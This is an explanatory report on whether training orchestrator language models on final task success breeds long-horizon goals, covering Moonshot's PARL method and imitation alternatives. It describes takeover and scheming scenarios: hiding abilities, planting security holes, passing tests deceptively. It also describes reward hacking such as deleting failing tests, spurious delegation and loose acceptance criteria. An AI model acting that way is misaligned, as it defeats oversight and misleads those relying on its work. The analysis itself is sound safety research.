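# Training Orchestrator Models on Final Task Success, and Whether It Makes Them Pursue Goals over Long Horizons

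## Orchestrators, outcome reward and the worry about goal-seeking AI

An orchestrator is a language model that divides a task, assigns the parts to other model instances, called subagents, and combines the results they report back. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. When software runs the commands a model writes, the model can also read files, run programs and start other model instances. Some of these teams are already large. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Kimi K2.6, which its maker Moonshot says can run up to 300 subagents over 4,000 coordinated steps, and a project in which sixteen instances of Anthropic's Claude together built a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor).

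A developer can train an orchestrator by giving it examples of good assignments to copy, or by letting it run whole jobs and scoring only the results. The second method worries some researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI. They argue that a model trained on the final results of long tasks may come to pursue its own goals, choose ways to reach them, and treat human control as an obstacle. An orchestrator fits this description unusually well because its jobs are long, its score can come only at the end, and it directs other systems.

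### One repair job, from instruction to final check

Suppose a company upgrades a software library that its payments system depends on, and 240 of the system's 3,000 automated tests now fail. Each test runs a small piece of the program and compares the result with the right answer. An engineer gives an orchestrator a single instruction, to make the system work with the new library without changing anything customers see, and lets it run up to twelve subagents at a time.

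The orchestrator first runs the tests and reads the error messages. The failures cluster in the code for dates, currency conversion and receipt printing, and it splits the work into twelve parts along those lines. It then writes twelve delegation calls, each of which is a decision to assign one piece of work and includes the text of the assignment. A careful call for the currency code names the files, lists the failing tests, mentions the function that the new library renamed, forbids changes to the tests and says what the report should contain. A careless call says only "get the currency tests to pass", and a subagent can satisfy that by deleting the tests.

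The subagents work at the same time, and each has only its assignment and the files it opens. Nine of the twelve report compatible repairs. Two report incompatible changes to the same shared file, and the last ran out of time. The orchestrator rewrites the shared file itself and gives the unfinished part, with a narrower instruction, to a fresh subagent. It runs the whole test suite and finds eleven remaining failures, because one repair broke something that another relied on. It makes one more delegation call to fix those. The suite then passes, and the orchestrator writes the engineer a summary and stops.

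That makes fourteen delegation calls, plus many smaller choices around them. Zhang sorts an orchestrator's decisions into five kinds: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop.

### Learning from examples and learning from results

Training means adjusting a model's weights so that some outputs become more likely and others less. Developers usually start by training the model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing. The training that follows matters more here.

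In imitation learning, the trainer collects examples of someone doing the task well and adjusts the weights until the model tends to take the same action in the same situation. For an orchestrator, the examples could be delegation calls by an expert engineer or a stronger model. Training the model to match these example calls one at a time is per-call imitation. The training signal doesn't depend on whether the payments system worked at the end, except that the trainer presumably chose examples from jobs that went well.

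In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own actions, without needing an expert to copy. A number called the reward measures how well things went, and the training algorithm makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* divides this process into timesteps, each with an observation, an action, a new observation and sometimes a reward. A sequence of timesteps makes up an episode, as a sequence of moves makes up a game of chess.

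Training then pushes up the discounted sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one, and with γ at 1 it counts in full. The optimisation horizon is the number of later steps whose rewards still count substantially.

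An outcome reward is a score for the final result, regardless of the steps that led to it. In the repair job, it might be 1 if all 3,000 tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. A reward given this rarely is called sparse, and it makes credit assignment, or working out how much each action contributed, difficult. All fourteen delegation calls share one score, so a careless call that happened to do no harm gets as much credit as the careful one that made the repair succeed. Moonshot trains Kimi's orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Zhang notes that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code does not show whether their developers train coordination that way.

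Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, distinguishes the unit that a developer chooses to call an episode from the unit that counts in practice, which is the period after an action during which consequences can still change the weights. "Episode" here always means the second. A training run that lasts from January to July cannot penalise a model for ignoring anything more than six months away, because no update depends on it. If the company scores the repair by the last test run on Friday, a crash three weeks later is outside the episode. If the company waits a month and scores the repair by customer complaints, the episode includes that month.

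### How the risk argument runs

Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide range of hard tasks, with people judging much of the work. Magma wants a system that can do scientific research, so it picks tasks that require long-range planning and unexpected solutions, and Alex becomes good at both. Alex also comes to understand how its training works. Because human judges make mistakes, some dishonest actions earn more reward than honest ones, and training favours them. While people are in control, Alex looks well behaved and occasionally cheats. Once many copies of Alex are working in the world, faster than anyone can follow, Alex's best plan is to take control of its own rewards or its own future. Cotra thinks this holds whether Alex wants reward or something else, since almost any motive is better served without human interference.

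Her conclusion that a takeover is more likely than not rests on three assumptions: companies race ahead, this kind of training scales up to transformative systems, and safety work stays basic. She adopts these assumptions to simplify the story and does not defend them as true.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) make the argument in terms closer to machine learning practice in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They say a model plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. They expect training to produce more of this planning over time, because planning uses limited data efficiently and matters most where early choices have late effects. Training directly on long tasks, such as running a large organisation, may also give models goals of wide scope, which apply over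 long periods or at large scale.

Planning could make an AI dangerous through instrumental strategies, which are things an agent does only because they help it reach a further goal. Staying in operation helps with nearly any goal, and so do money, access and the cooperation of others. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Ngo and his co-authors quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats instrumental convergence as the strongest argument for catastrophe through power-seeking AI, and finds it strongest if we expect AI systems to plan in pursuit of objectives.

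Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's argument in six premises: (1) by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) well-aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this will scale up until humanity is disempowered; and (6) that will be a catastrophe. Thorstad disputes the argument, chiefly because the fact that power is useful for many goals does not show that agents would pursue it at any cost.

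Ngo and colleagues point out that in the coffee example, survival helps the coffee-fetcher only until it has fetched the coffee. The same applies to the repair job. An orchestrator that aims at a passing test suite on Friday would benefit from wider access to the company's servers, extra computing time and not being switched off before then, but none of these would help it after Friday.

### Three claims about what the training does

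The argument moves between three claims that need separate evidence:

(a) Training on outcomes makes the model better at long plans.

(b) It makes the model do whatever raises success within the episode, whether or not the developers intended it.

(c) It gives the model goals that reach past the episode.

Claim (a) is about skill, and models have clearly become better at long tasks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February's *International AI Safety Report* that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Models released since then can complete much longer tasks. But these figures do not isolate the effect of outcome reward. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of the recent gain to work done after a model's initial training, including letting models compute for longer before they answer.

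Claim (b) concerns behaviour, including reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated robot claw that people were training to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it looked to the human judges as if it was holding it. In the repair job, a model's delegation calls might similarly drift towards "get the currency tests to pass", because subagents given that instruction delete awkward tests, the suite passes and the reward is 1. A model can learn this without representing reward at all. Carlsmith distinguishes models that aim at the reward itself from models that aim at something that happened to go along with reward, and either kind could write that call.

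Claim (c) is about what the model pursues after its work has been scored. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes. It might learn to get as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or over all time. An orchestrator with the second kind of goal might repair the payments system very well in order to stay in the company's software for years.

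Most of the catastrophic risk comes from (c), because a takeover would take time. Carlsmith points out that if no AI takeover could succeed for at least six months, a model that cares only about reward within a shorter episode gains nothing by preparing for one. It would also have reason to hand over evidence that other AI systems were planning a takeover, if doing so earned reward. Such a model is also easier to catch, because it will behave badly in plain view when it knows that bad behaviour earns reward in that episode. A model with goals past the episode has reason to wait. It can pass such tests, hide some of its abilities, or plant security holes in a laboratory's code for later use, even if this slightly lowers its score.

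(b) can still be harmful. A model that deletes tests in payments software can do a lot of damage within days. A short horizon also protects less as episodes get longer, since a month-long episode gives a reward-seeking model a reason to join any scheme that would earn it reward within the month.

Cotra's story also straddles (b) and (c). She defines reward as a sum that stops at the end of the current episode, yet after the takeover Alex may go on forcing its rewards high indefinitely. One of her examples is a model that cares about the number recorded for an episode in some data centre, and would therefore seize the data centre and defend it to stop anyone changing the number. Carlsmith discusses a similar model, which wants its record never to be edited. He does not count it as seeking reward on the episode, because guarding a record has no end date. On his definitions, part of what Cotra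 derives from reward-seeking already requires (c).

It is tempting to take the progress behind (a) as a sign that (c) is on its way. But consider two orchestrators. One cares only that the tests pass on Friday. The other cares about its influence over the company in ten years and repairs the code well in order to keep it. Both plan days ahead, both finish the job, and both score 1. In the language of probability, an observation shifts the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio

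P(observation | hypothesis true) ÷ P(observation | hypothesis false),

and for success on long tasks that ratio is close to 1 when the hypothesis is (c). It may be a little below 1. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that a model which scores well only for the sake of a distant goal carries extra reasoning that training never uses, and that this reasoning may wither, leaving a model that simply tries to score well.

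Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the same point with a simple agent. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, each of which required one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always sensible. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. Its skill had carried over to the new setting, but its goal was wrong, which no measurement of how well it collected keys during training could have revealed.

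*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay, similarly separates two assumptions in the idea of a consequentialist planner. The first is that training yields models which plan to achieve outcomes they prefer, and the second is that those preferences hold in every context and extend beyond the episode. The essay accepts that AI systems will push towards a user's goal and find ways round obstacles, but not that they must therefore have the preferences that the takeover stories require.

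(a) and (c) are linked. A far-reaching goal is dangerous only in a model that can plan for it, and the training that builds this skill might also build the goal. Carlsmith suspects that longer training episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode at least somewhat more likely, though he calls part of this intuition hazy. Overall, he puts the chance that a model would perform well in training in substantial part as a way of getting power later at about 25 per cent. This estimate assumes standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks, and a model that is already coherently goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat better than human. It is a judgement about the effects of training, and a better score on long tasks would do little to confirm or refute it.

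Direct evidence on (c) would come from a choice in which the model gives up reward inside the episode for something after it. For example, an orchestrator might use scarce time to hide a login in the payments system for a later copy of itself, leaving some tests failing. Carlsmith proposes offering models such trades during training and adjusting the weights to discourage accepting them. He expects this to work on models that do not yet understand that they are in training. A model that does understand could refuse the trade to protect its goal from the adjustment, and its refusal would look the same as that of a model with no such goal.

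## How an orchestrator is trained on final task success

How far these worries apply to real orchestrators depends on what their training rewards, and few developers publish that. The fullest account is Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), which describes Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the method that taught the model to direct a group of subagents.

### One round of training

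The orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 has two tools for delegation. The first creates a subagent from a name and a written description of its role. The second gives that subagent a written task and returns a single message when the subagent finishes. In an example from the Kimi Team, the model works through 24 hours of video-game footage in 32 files. The orchestrator created one subagent for each file and told each one which file to analyse and where to save the results. Later it created nine more subagents to make short clips, and its assignment to one of them included the exact command to run.

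A round of training starts with a task and a set of separate attempts at it, which researchers call rollouts. The current model makes every attempt as orchestrator. Its subagents are earlier versions of the model with fixed weights, and Moonshot begins with small ones, to save computing power, before moving to larger ones. When an attempt ends, it receives one score, r. The algorithm then subtracts the average score of all the attempts at the same task:

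advantage of attempt j = r(x, yⱼ) − r̄(x)

Here x is the task, yⱼ is what the orchestrator wrote in attempt j, and r̄(x) is the average. Training makes the text of an above-average attempt more likely and the text of a below-average one less likely.

Suppose the orchestrator tries the payments repair from the previous section eight times, and the full test suite passes in two of the attempts. The average score is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed one has −0.25. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the orchestrator wrote in a successful attempt gets the same +0.75, including those in every delegation call, careful or careless, and in the closing summary for the engineer. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the outcome.

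The complete formula adds two safeguards against changing the model too fast:

(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ [ Clip(πθ/πold, α, β) · (r(x, yⱼ) − r̄(x)) − τ · (log(πθ/πold))² ]

The sums run over all attempts j and all tokens i, and N is the total number of tokens. πθ is the probability the current weights give a token, and πold is the probability under the weights that produced the attempt. Once the ratio between the two leaves the band set by α and β, that token no longer moves the weights towards a higher score. The last term, with strength τ, penalises large changes in probability in either direction. The Kimi Team found the clipping at α and β essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

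The formula has no discount factor, so a delegation call in the first minute gets the same credit as the last action before the score. The optimisation horizon therefore covers the whole episode.

To the orchestrator, a subagent's report is an observation, like the output of a test run or a web search. It influences what the orchestrator writes next, but training leaves the report's text out of the loss and never adjusts any weights to make that text more or less likely.

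The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. If the orchestrator and subagents learned at the same time, the orchestrator would have to adapt to subagents that kept changing, and training could become unstable. It would also be hard to divide credit between them, since a correct final answer can hide a subagent's mistake and a wrong one can follow from mostly good work. Moonshot AI's user guide, *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, goes further and claims that with frozen subagents, all credit and responsibility clearly belong to the orchestrator's scheduling.

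Freezing the subagents settles which model to update, but the fourteen delegation calls in the repair job still share one score. That score also still depends partly on luck, because a frozen subagent can succeed at an assignment on one attempt and fail at it on the next.

### Two extra rewards that fade out

An orchestrator that starts out bad at delegating may never get better at it. Suppose it repairs the payments system in 40 per cent of attempts when it works alone but only 25 per cent when it splits the work, because its assignments are still vague. With practice, splitting the work might succeed 60 per cent of the time. But the update is based only on the attempts made so far, in which working alone succeeded more often, so it trains the model to delegate less. Soon the model hardly delegates and gets almost no practice at it. The Kimi Team calls this serial collapse.

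To prevent it, Moonshot adds a reward for creating subagents. That invites a second failure, in which the orchestrator starts large numbers of subagents without dividing the task in any useful way. This is spurious parallelism, which the Kimi Team classes as reward hacking. A further reward, for the share of assigned subtasks that subagents complete, is meant to stop it. The whole reward is

r_PARL = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

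where r_perf scores the success and quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish is the completion rate. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count. Both shrink to zero over the course of training, so that the finished model has optimised the task outcome. Adding rewards for intermediate steps in this way is reward shaping.

Moonshot does not publish the size of the weights or how quickly they shrink. The table below uses invented values. Both weights start at 0.1, and r_parallel is 1 for attempts with many subagents and 0 for attempts with none.

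| Attempt at the repair job | r_perf | r_parallel | r_finish | Reward early in training | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, tests fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve sensible parts, nine completed, tests fail | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Fifty pointless jobs, none completed, tests fail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Fifty trivial jobs, all completed, tests fail | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
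| Works alone, tests pass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve sensible parts, all completed, tests pass | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |

Early in training, the extra reward terms score a failed attempt that split the task into twelve sensible parts higher than a failed attempt at working alone, so the model learns to delegate before delegating improves its success rate. These terms also provide a signal when every attempt fails, which the outcome alone cannot do.

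In the fourth row, fifty trivial jobs, such as listing the files in a folder, earn more than twelve sensible ones of which three went unfinished, because the completion rate penalises impossible assignments but not useless ones. A subagent that completes its job by deleting the failing tests may also count as finished. The outcome term and the shrinking of the weights have to correct for these weaknesses.

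Spurious parallelism is an example of claim (b) from the previous section, but not evidence for claim (c). The Kimi Team gives no figures for how often either failure occurred and shows no training run without the extra terms.

### Counting time by the slowest subagent

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt may take. It measures length in critical steps, an idea borrowed from project planning, where the longest chain of dependent jobs determines when the project can finish. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or launches a group of subagents that work in parallel. The count is

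CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

where S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number that subagent i takes in that stage. Only the slowest subagent in each group counts.

Here is the repair job again, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Slowest subagent's steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
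| Run the tests | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Launch twelve subagents | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Rewrite the shared file | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reassign the unfinished part | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Run the whole suite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delegate the last repair | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Run the suite again | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | | 58 |

If the other eleven subagents in the second stage took 20 steps each, the system took 278 steps in total. Splitting the 30-step part into two 15-step parts would reduce the critical steps from 58 to 48, because the slowest subagent would then take only 20. Splitting one of the 20-step parts would leave the critical steps at 58. So would adding ten subagents with nothing useful to do, which means an orchestrator neither gains nor loses on this measure by adding unnecessary subagents.

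With a cap of 50 critical steps, the first plan runs out of steps and probably scores 0, while the second finishes and scores 1. The limit therefore makes the outcome reward favor working quickly, even after λ₁ and λ₂ have reached zero.

The training tasks also favor delegation. The Kimi Team wrote artificial tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within its step limit, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The instructions never mention working in parallel, but delegation succeeds more often on these tasks. Accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together during training. The extra rewards, the time limit and the choice of tasks would each produce this result.

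The orchestrator, which is the model PARL trains, can make very few decisions even in a job of thousands of steps. When Moonshot AI tested Kimi K2.5 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, it allowed the orchestrator 15 steps and each subagent 100. For the later K2.6, Moonshot describes jobs of up to 4,000 steps in which the main agent oversees 15. These figures are for finished models, and training episodes may differ. A job's length in hours is different from the number of decisions that share its score, and anyone making an argument about long-horizon training needs to specify which they mean.

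### Other ways to train an orchestrator

Many designers state a goal of success at low cost. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, write it as

maximise E[ 1{Success} − λ · Cost ]

where E means the average over many attempts, 1{Success} is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and λ sets how much success a unit of cost is worth. Cost can mean money, time, tokens or tool calls. Under this objective, an extra subagent that costs c is worth calling only if it raises the chance of success by more than λ times c. With λ at 0.1 per dollar, a three-dollar subagent has to add 30 percentage points.

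The orchestrator in AOrchestra has only two actions, delegating and finishing, so it never edits a file or searches the web itself. For each delegation it chooses an instruction, the background information to pass on, the tools the subagent may use and the model that will do the work.

Despite the stated objective, Ruan and colleagues did not use it as a reward for updating the model's weights. They collected sequences of delegation calls by an expert and trained the orchestrator to reproduce them:

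maximise Σₜ log p(aₜ* | sₜ)

where aₜ* is the expert's action in situation sₜ. This is per-call imitation. It improved the orchestrator's first-attempt score on GAIA, a test of practical questions that require several steps and tools, by 11.51 per cent. They then left the weights alone and had another model repeatedly rewrite the orchestrator's instructions after looking at its runs, their results and their costs. That raised the GAIA score by 3.03 per cent and cut the average cost by 18.5 per cent. They suggest reinforcement learning as an option for others.

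Before any training, AOrchestra with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator answered 80 per cent of GAIA questions correctly on the first attempt, against 66 per cent for the best rival framework running on the same model. So a model can manage a team well without having been rewarded for it, and good orchestration in a finished product is little evidence of how its developer trained it.

*E³-Orch* (2026) comes closer to Moonshot's method. Its orchestrator sets milestones, plans which jobs depend on which, delegates the work, and revises the plan as results come in. Only the orchestrator is trained, while the models that carry out the work are frozen. It is rewarded for task performance, low cost, and completeness, which means that its plans are well formed and the system can execute them, so a plan can earn credit for its form as well as its result.

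PARL scores complete attempts against one another, and two attempts may differ in dozens of ways. The main difference in *E³-Orch* is that training branches at the orchestration decisions, so several alternatives share the same beginning. Suppose two versions of the repair job are identical until the orchestrator splits the currency code, which one version gives to a single subagent and the other gives to three. A difference in their scores is much better evidence about that choice than a difference between two unrelated attempts would be, although luck later in the job can still affect the scores.

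| Method | What training rewards | How often | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2.5*, early in PARL | Task outcome, creating subagents, completed subtasks | One combined score per attempt | The orchestrator's weights |
| *Kimi K2.5*, end of PARL | Task outcome | One score per attempt | The orchestrator's weights |
| AOrchestra, fine-tuning | Nothing; the model copies an expert | Every action has a model answer | The orchestrator's weights |
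| AOrchestra, rewriting instructions | Success and cost guide the edits | After each round of runs | The orchestrator's instructions |
| *E³-Orch* | Performance, low cost, well-formed plans | On alternative branches | The orchestrator's weights |

Little research so far trains the orchestrator itself. Zhang reviewed 84 works, chosen for relevance rather than to cover the whole field. Of these, 23 assign reward or credit to individual agents and eight assign it to the orchestrator. Two assign it to single messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without a given message. Zhang places Puppeteer, HALO and ParaManager among the systems that directly study reward design and how orchestration is learned, but address credit assignment only indirectly. None of the 84 works uses a dedicated reinforcement learning method to train the decision to stop.

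### How much of the training depends on final success alone

By the end of PARL, the model is rewarded almost entirely for final success, but several other influences have already shaped it.

Before any reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tunes the model to imitate responses synthesised from older Kimi models and in-house expert models, with some human annotation. This is meant to teach the model to reason step by step and use tools precisely. PARL therefore starts with a capable agent and adjusts how it works with other agents.

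The early rewards may also leave lasting habits. Moonshot AI says the extra terms are there to force the habit of working in parallel. Once those terms are gone, outcome reward will remove the habit only where it lowers the score compared with other attempts. It won't change an orchestrator that always delegates if that orchestrator succeeds as often as one that sometimes works alone. The Kimi Team describes a similar effect from limits on text length, where models trained under rigid token budgets kept cutting their reasoning short even when they had room for more.

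To avoid this, Moonshot alternates between two training phases. In one, answers can be as long as the system allows. In the other, a correct answer earns a reward only if it fits within a token budget. This budget is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers and applies only to tasks the model already solves often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, this cut output by 25 to 30 per cent with little loss in performance. PARL builds on the same algorithms, though Moonshot does not say whether it used the token budget when training orchestrators.

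Success can also be a matter of judgement. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a test suite, but for work with no single right answer, Moonshot uses another model as a judge of helpfulness, level of detail, appearance and how strictly the result follows the instructions. It also uses such judges for coding and search agents, alongside automated checks. When a model is the judge, the outcome reward is partly a prediction of what people at Moonshot would approve of. A model can get a high score from the judge for a mediocre result, so Moonshot uses several alternative grading guides.

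The published results do not separate these influences. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6 per cent as a single agent and 78.4 per cent with subagents. But a single agent that cleared its history whenever its working memory filled up scored 74.9 per cent, so much of the apparent gain from teamwork came from managing memory. On Moonshot's own benchmark, subagents raised the score from 41.6 to 58.3 per cent, but Moonshot designed those tasks to reward splitting up the work. Both results compare a team with a single agent. Measuring what PARL contributed would require comparing the trained orchestrator with the same model before PARL, or with one trained by imitation alone, and the Kimi Team reports neither comparison.

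### What developers have disclosed since

Moonshot AI says PARL is also the basis for agent coordination in Kimi K2.6, which it released in April 2026. K2.6 can run three times as many subagents as K2.5, but Moonshot has not explained how its training data or methods changed.

Moonshot released K3, a much larger model, in July 2026 and now uses it in Agent Swarm, its product for running teams of subagents. In one job described in the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 analysed 391 gravitational-wave events with more than 20 subagents working at once. Neither the post nor the abstract of the later technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions a reward for delegation. The abstract describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with attempts that can run to a million tokens.

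*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a commentary on that report, describes how Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three task areas and three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then distilled them into a single model by training it to reproduce their behaviour. If a K3 orchestrator learned to delegate this way, it was trained last to imitate teachers that had themselves learned from reward, so the method used in the last stage is a poor guide to where the behaviour came from.

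Moonshot AI also lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations. The model may make decisions the user did not expect when it meets a small problem or an unclear request. The company attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, and advises users who need firm boundaries to write them into the model's instructions. This is a developer's explanation of its own product, and the post does not compare K3 with a version trained on shorter tasks. The explanation fits claim (b), since a model that continues despite an ambiguity will often finish more tasks than one that stops to ask. It is not evidence about whether K3 has goals that last beyond a task.

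OpenAI and Anthropic disclose less. Zhang, whose search ended on 4 May 2026, found that their public material describes how people use the products. OpenAI presents its Codex app as a command centre for coding agents working in parallel, and Anthropic lets users of Claude Code define their own subagents. If either company trains coordination by reinforcement learning, it has not published the reward, the episode length or whether the subagents also learn.

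## What outcome reward and per-call imitation teach about a single delegation

Moonshot scores each attempt as a whole and uses that score to train the orchestrator on every word it wrote. Ruan and colleagues trained AOrchestra's orchestrator to reproduce an expert's calls one at a time. The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in a job with one decision, which is small enough to work out by hand.

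Suppose the receipt-printing module of the payments system has no automated tests, so the orchestrator has to write acceptance criteria, the conditions a finished repair must meet. It then delegates the repair to a frozen subagent, and a program checks the result against the criteria and records a pass or a fail. Strict criteria might require the totals on 500 old receipts to match to the cent, while loose criteria might require only that the module prints a receipt without crashing. The rates below are invented.

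| Criteria | Passes and is correct | Passes but is wrong | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Loose | 40% | 50% | 10% |

The subagent gets the module right less often under loose criteria because it stops as soon as a receipt prints. The orchestrator initially chooses loose criteria 10 per cent of the time, as does the engineer who supplies the demonstrations. At that rate, 54 per cent of attempts pass and 49 per cent are correct.

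### From the final score to a single call

Write τ (tau) for one episode, the whole sequence of situations and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, and R(τ) for its final score. An action here is a whole delegation call or a whole set of criteria. The trainer wants the weights θ (theta) that make the average score as high as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)] = Σ p_θ(τ) · R(τ)

The sum runs over all possible episodes, and p_θ(τ) is the probability of each. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises J fastest. The weights affect J only by making some episodes more likely than others, and the probability of an episode is a product:

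p_θ(τ) = p(s₁) · Πₜ πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the orchestrator takes action aₜ in situation sₜ, and p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world then produces the next situation, sₜ₊₁. Frozen subagents are part of the world in this formula.

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, goes from here to the update in two moves. The first uses the identity ∇p = p · ∇log p, which turns the gradient back into an average over episodes:

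∇J = E[ R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ) ]

The second uses the fact that the logarithm of a product is a sum. The terms for the world do not contain θ, so they vanish, and only the orchestrator's own choices remain:

∇J = E[ Σₜ R(τ) · ∇log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The factor ∇log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) is the change to the weights that makes the action more likely, and R(τ) sets how strongly to apply it. A trainer can estimate the expression by running jobs and recording scores, without modeling how the subagents behave. *Kimi K2.5* uses a version of this update with safeguards.

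When an episode contains several rewards, an action cannot affect the ones that came before it. *Extra Material*, a supplement to OpenAI's course on reinforcement learning, proves that those earlier rewards contribute nothing to the action's update on average, so the trainer can drop them. When the only reward comes at the end, there are no earlier rewards to drop, so the updates for the acceptance criteria and the last delegation call are both weighted by the full score.

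Now average over all the episodes in which the orchestrator took action aₜ in situation sₜ. The average final score in those episodes is Q(sₜ, aₜ). The average over every action it might have taken there is V(sₜ). Subtracting V leaves the average update unchanged, so

∇J = E[ Σₜ (Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)) · ∇log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Q depends on everything between the call and the score: how the subagent reads the assignment, what it reports, what the orchestrator does with the report, and how the final check goes. Training makes a call more likely to the extent that the result is better than usual from that situation. Because Q also depends on the orchestrator's current habits, a call that helps only if the orchestrator reads the subagent's report carefully gets little credit while the orchestrator still skims reports.

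Good calls can be distinguished from bad ones only across episodes, not within a single one. If a call makes no difference to the result, its Q equals V, and the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out across episodes.

In the receipts job the orchestrator chooses between two options, so one number controls the choice. This is the logit z for "loose", and the probability of choosing loose criteria is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The factor ∇log π for this number is 1 − p, or 0.9, when the orchestrator chose loose criteria, and −p, or −0.1, when it chose strict ones. If the score is 1 for a pass, the gradient is

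0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) × 0.5 = 0.081 − 0.045 = +0.036

which is the same as p(1 − p) times the difference in pass rates, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4. If the score is 1 only when the module is really correct, loose criteria are worth 0.4 and strict ones 0.5, and the gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.009.

The signal against loose criteria is both smaller and harder to detect. Lambert explains that subtracting an average score reduces the noise in the update, and that the noise is worse when rewards are sparse. In the receipts job, with the average subtracted, it takes about 14 episodes for the typical error in the estimated gradient to shrink to the size of the gradient itself when passing earns the reward, and about 275 when correctness earns it.

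If the trainer rewards passing for long enough, the orchestrator eventually writes loose criteria every time. The pass rate rises from 54 to 90 per cent, while the share of correct modules falls from 49 to 40 per cent.

### Copying calls one at a time

Per-call imitation minimises the imitation objective from AOrchestra with its sign reversed, added up over the recorded episodes:

L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log πθ(aₜⁱ | sₜⁱ)

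where i numbers the episodes and aₜⁱ is what the demonstrator did in situation sₜⁱ. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse this loss, which is also the one that language models minimise when they learn to predict text. It has one term per call, and R appears in none of them.

Stanford's lecture slides *Policy Gradients* (2026) describe the policy gradient as "Imitation gradient, but weighted by reward".

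In the receipts job, the imitation gradient for the logit is q − p, where q is the demonstrator's share of loose criteria. The gradient here is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If the engineer had chosen loose criteria 30 per cent of the time, the gradient would start at +0.2 and shrink to zero as the orchestrator reached 30 per cent, regardless of the pass rates.

Under imitation, the situations are fixed in advance, so the orchestrator trains on the situation the engineer faced at the fifth call, regardless of what it would have written at the fourth. No choice at the fourth call can make the fifth easier, so training cannot favour a choice for that reason. *instrumentality makes agents agenty*, a LessWrong essay, applies this argument to models that predict text, which cannot improve their later scores by steering what comes next when the text is already written. The essay allows a small exception, in which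 a model makes a slightly worse early prediction because doing so helps with later ones.

Although the loss splits into separate calls, the model does not. Every call uses the same weights, so correcting one can change the others.

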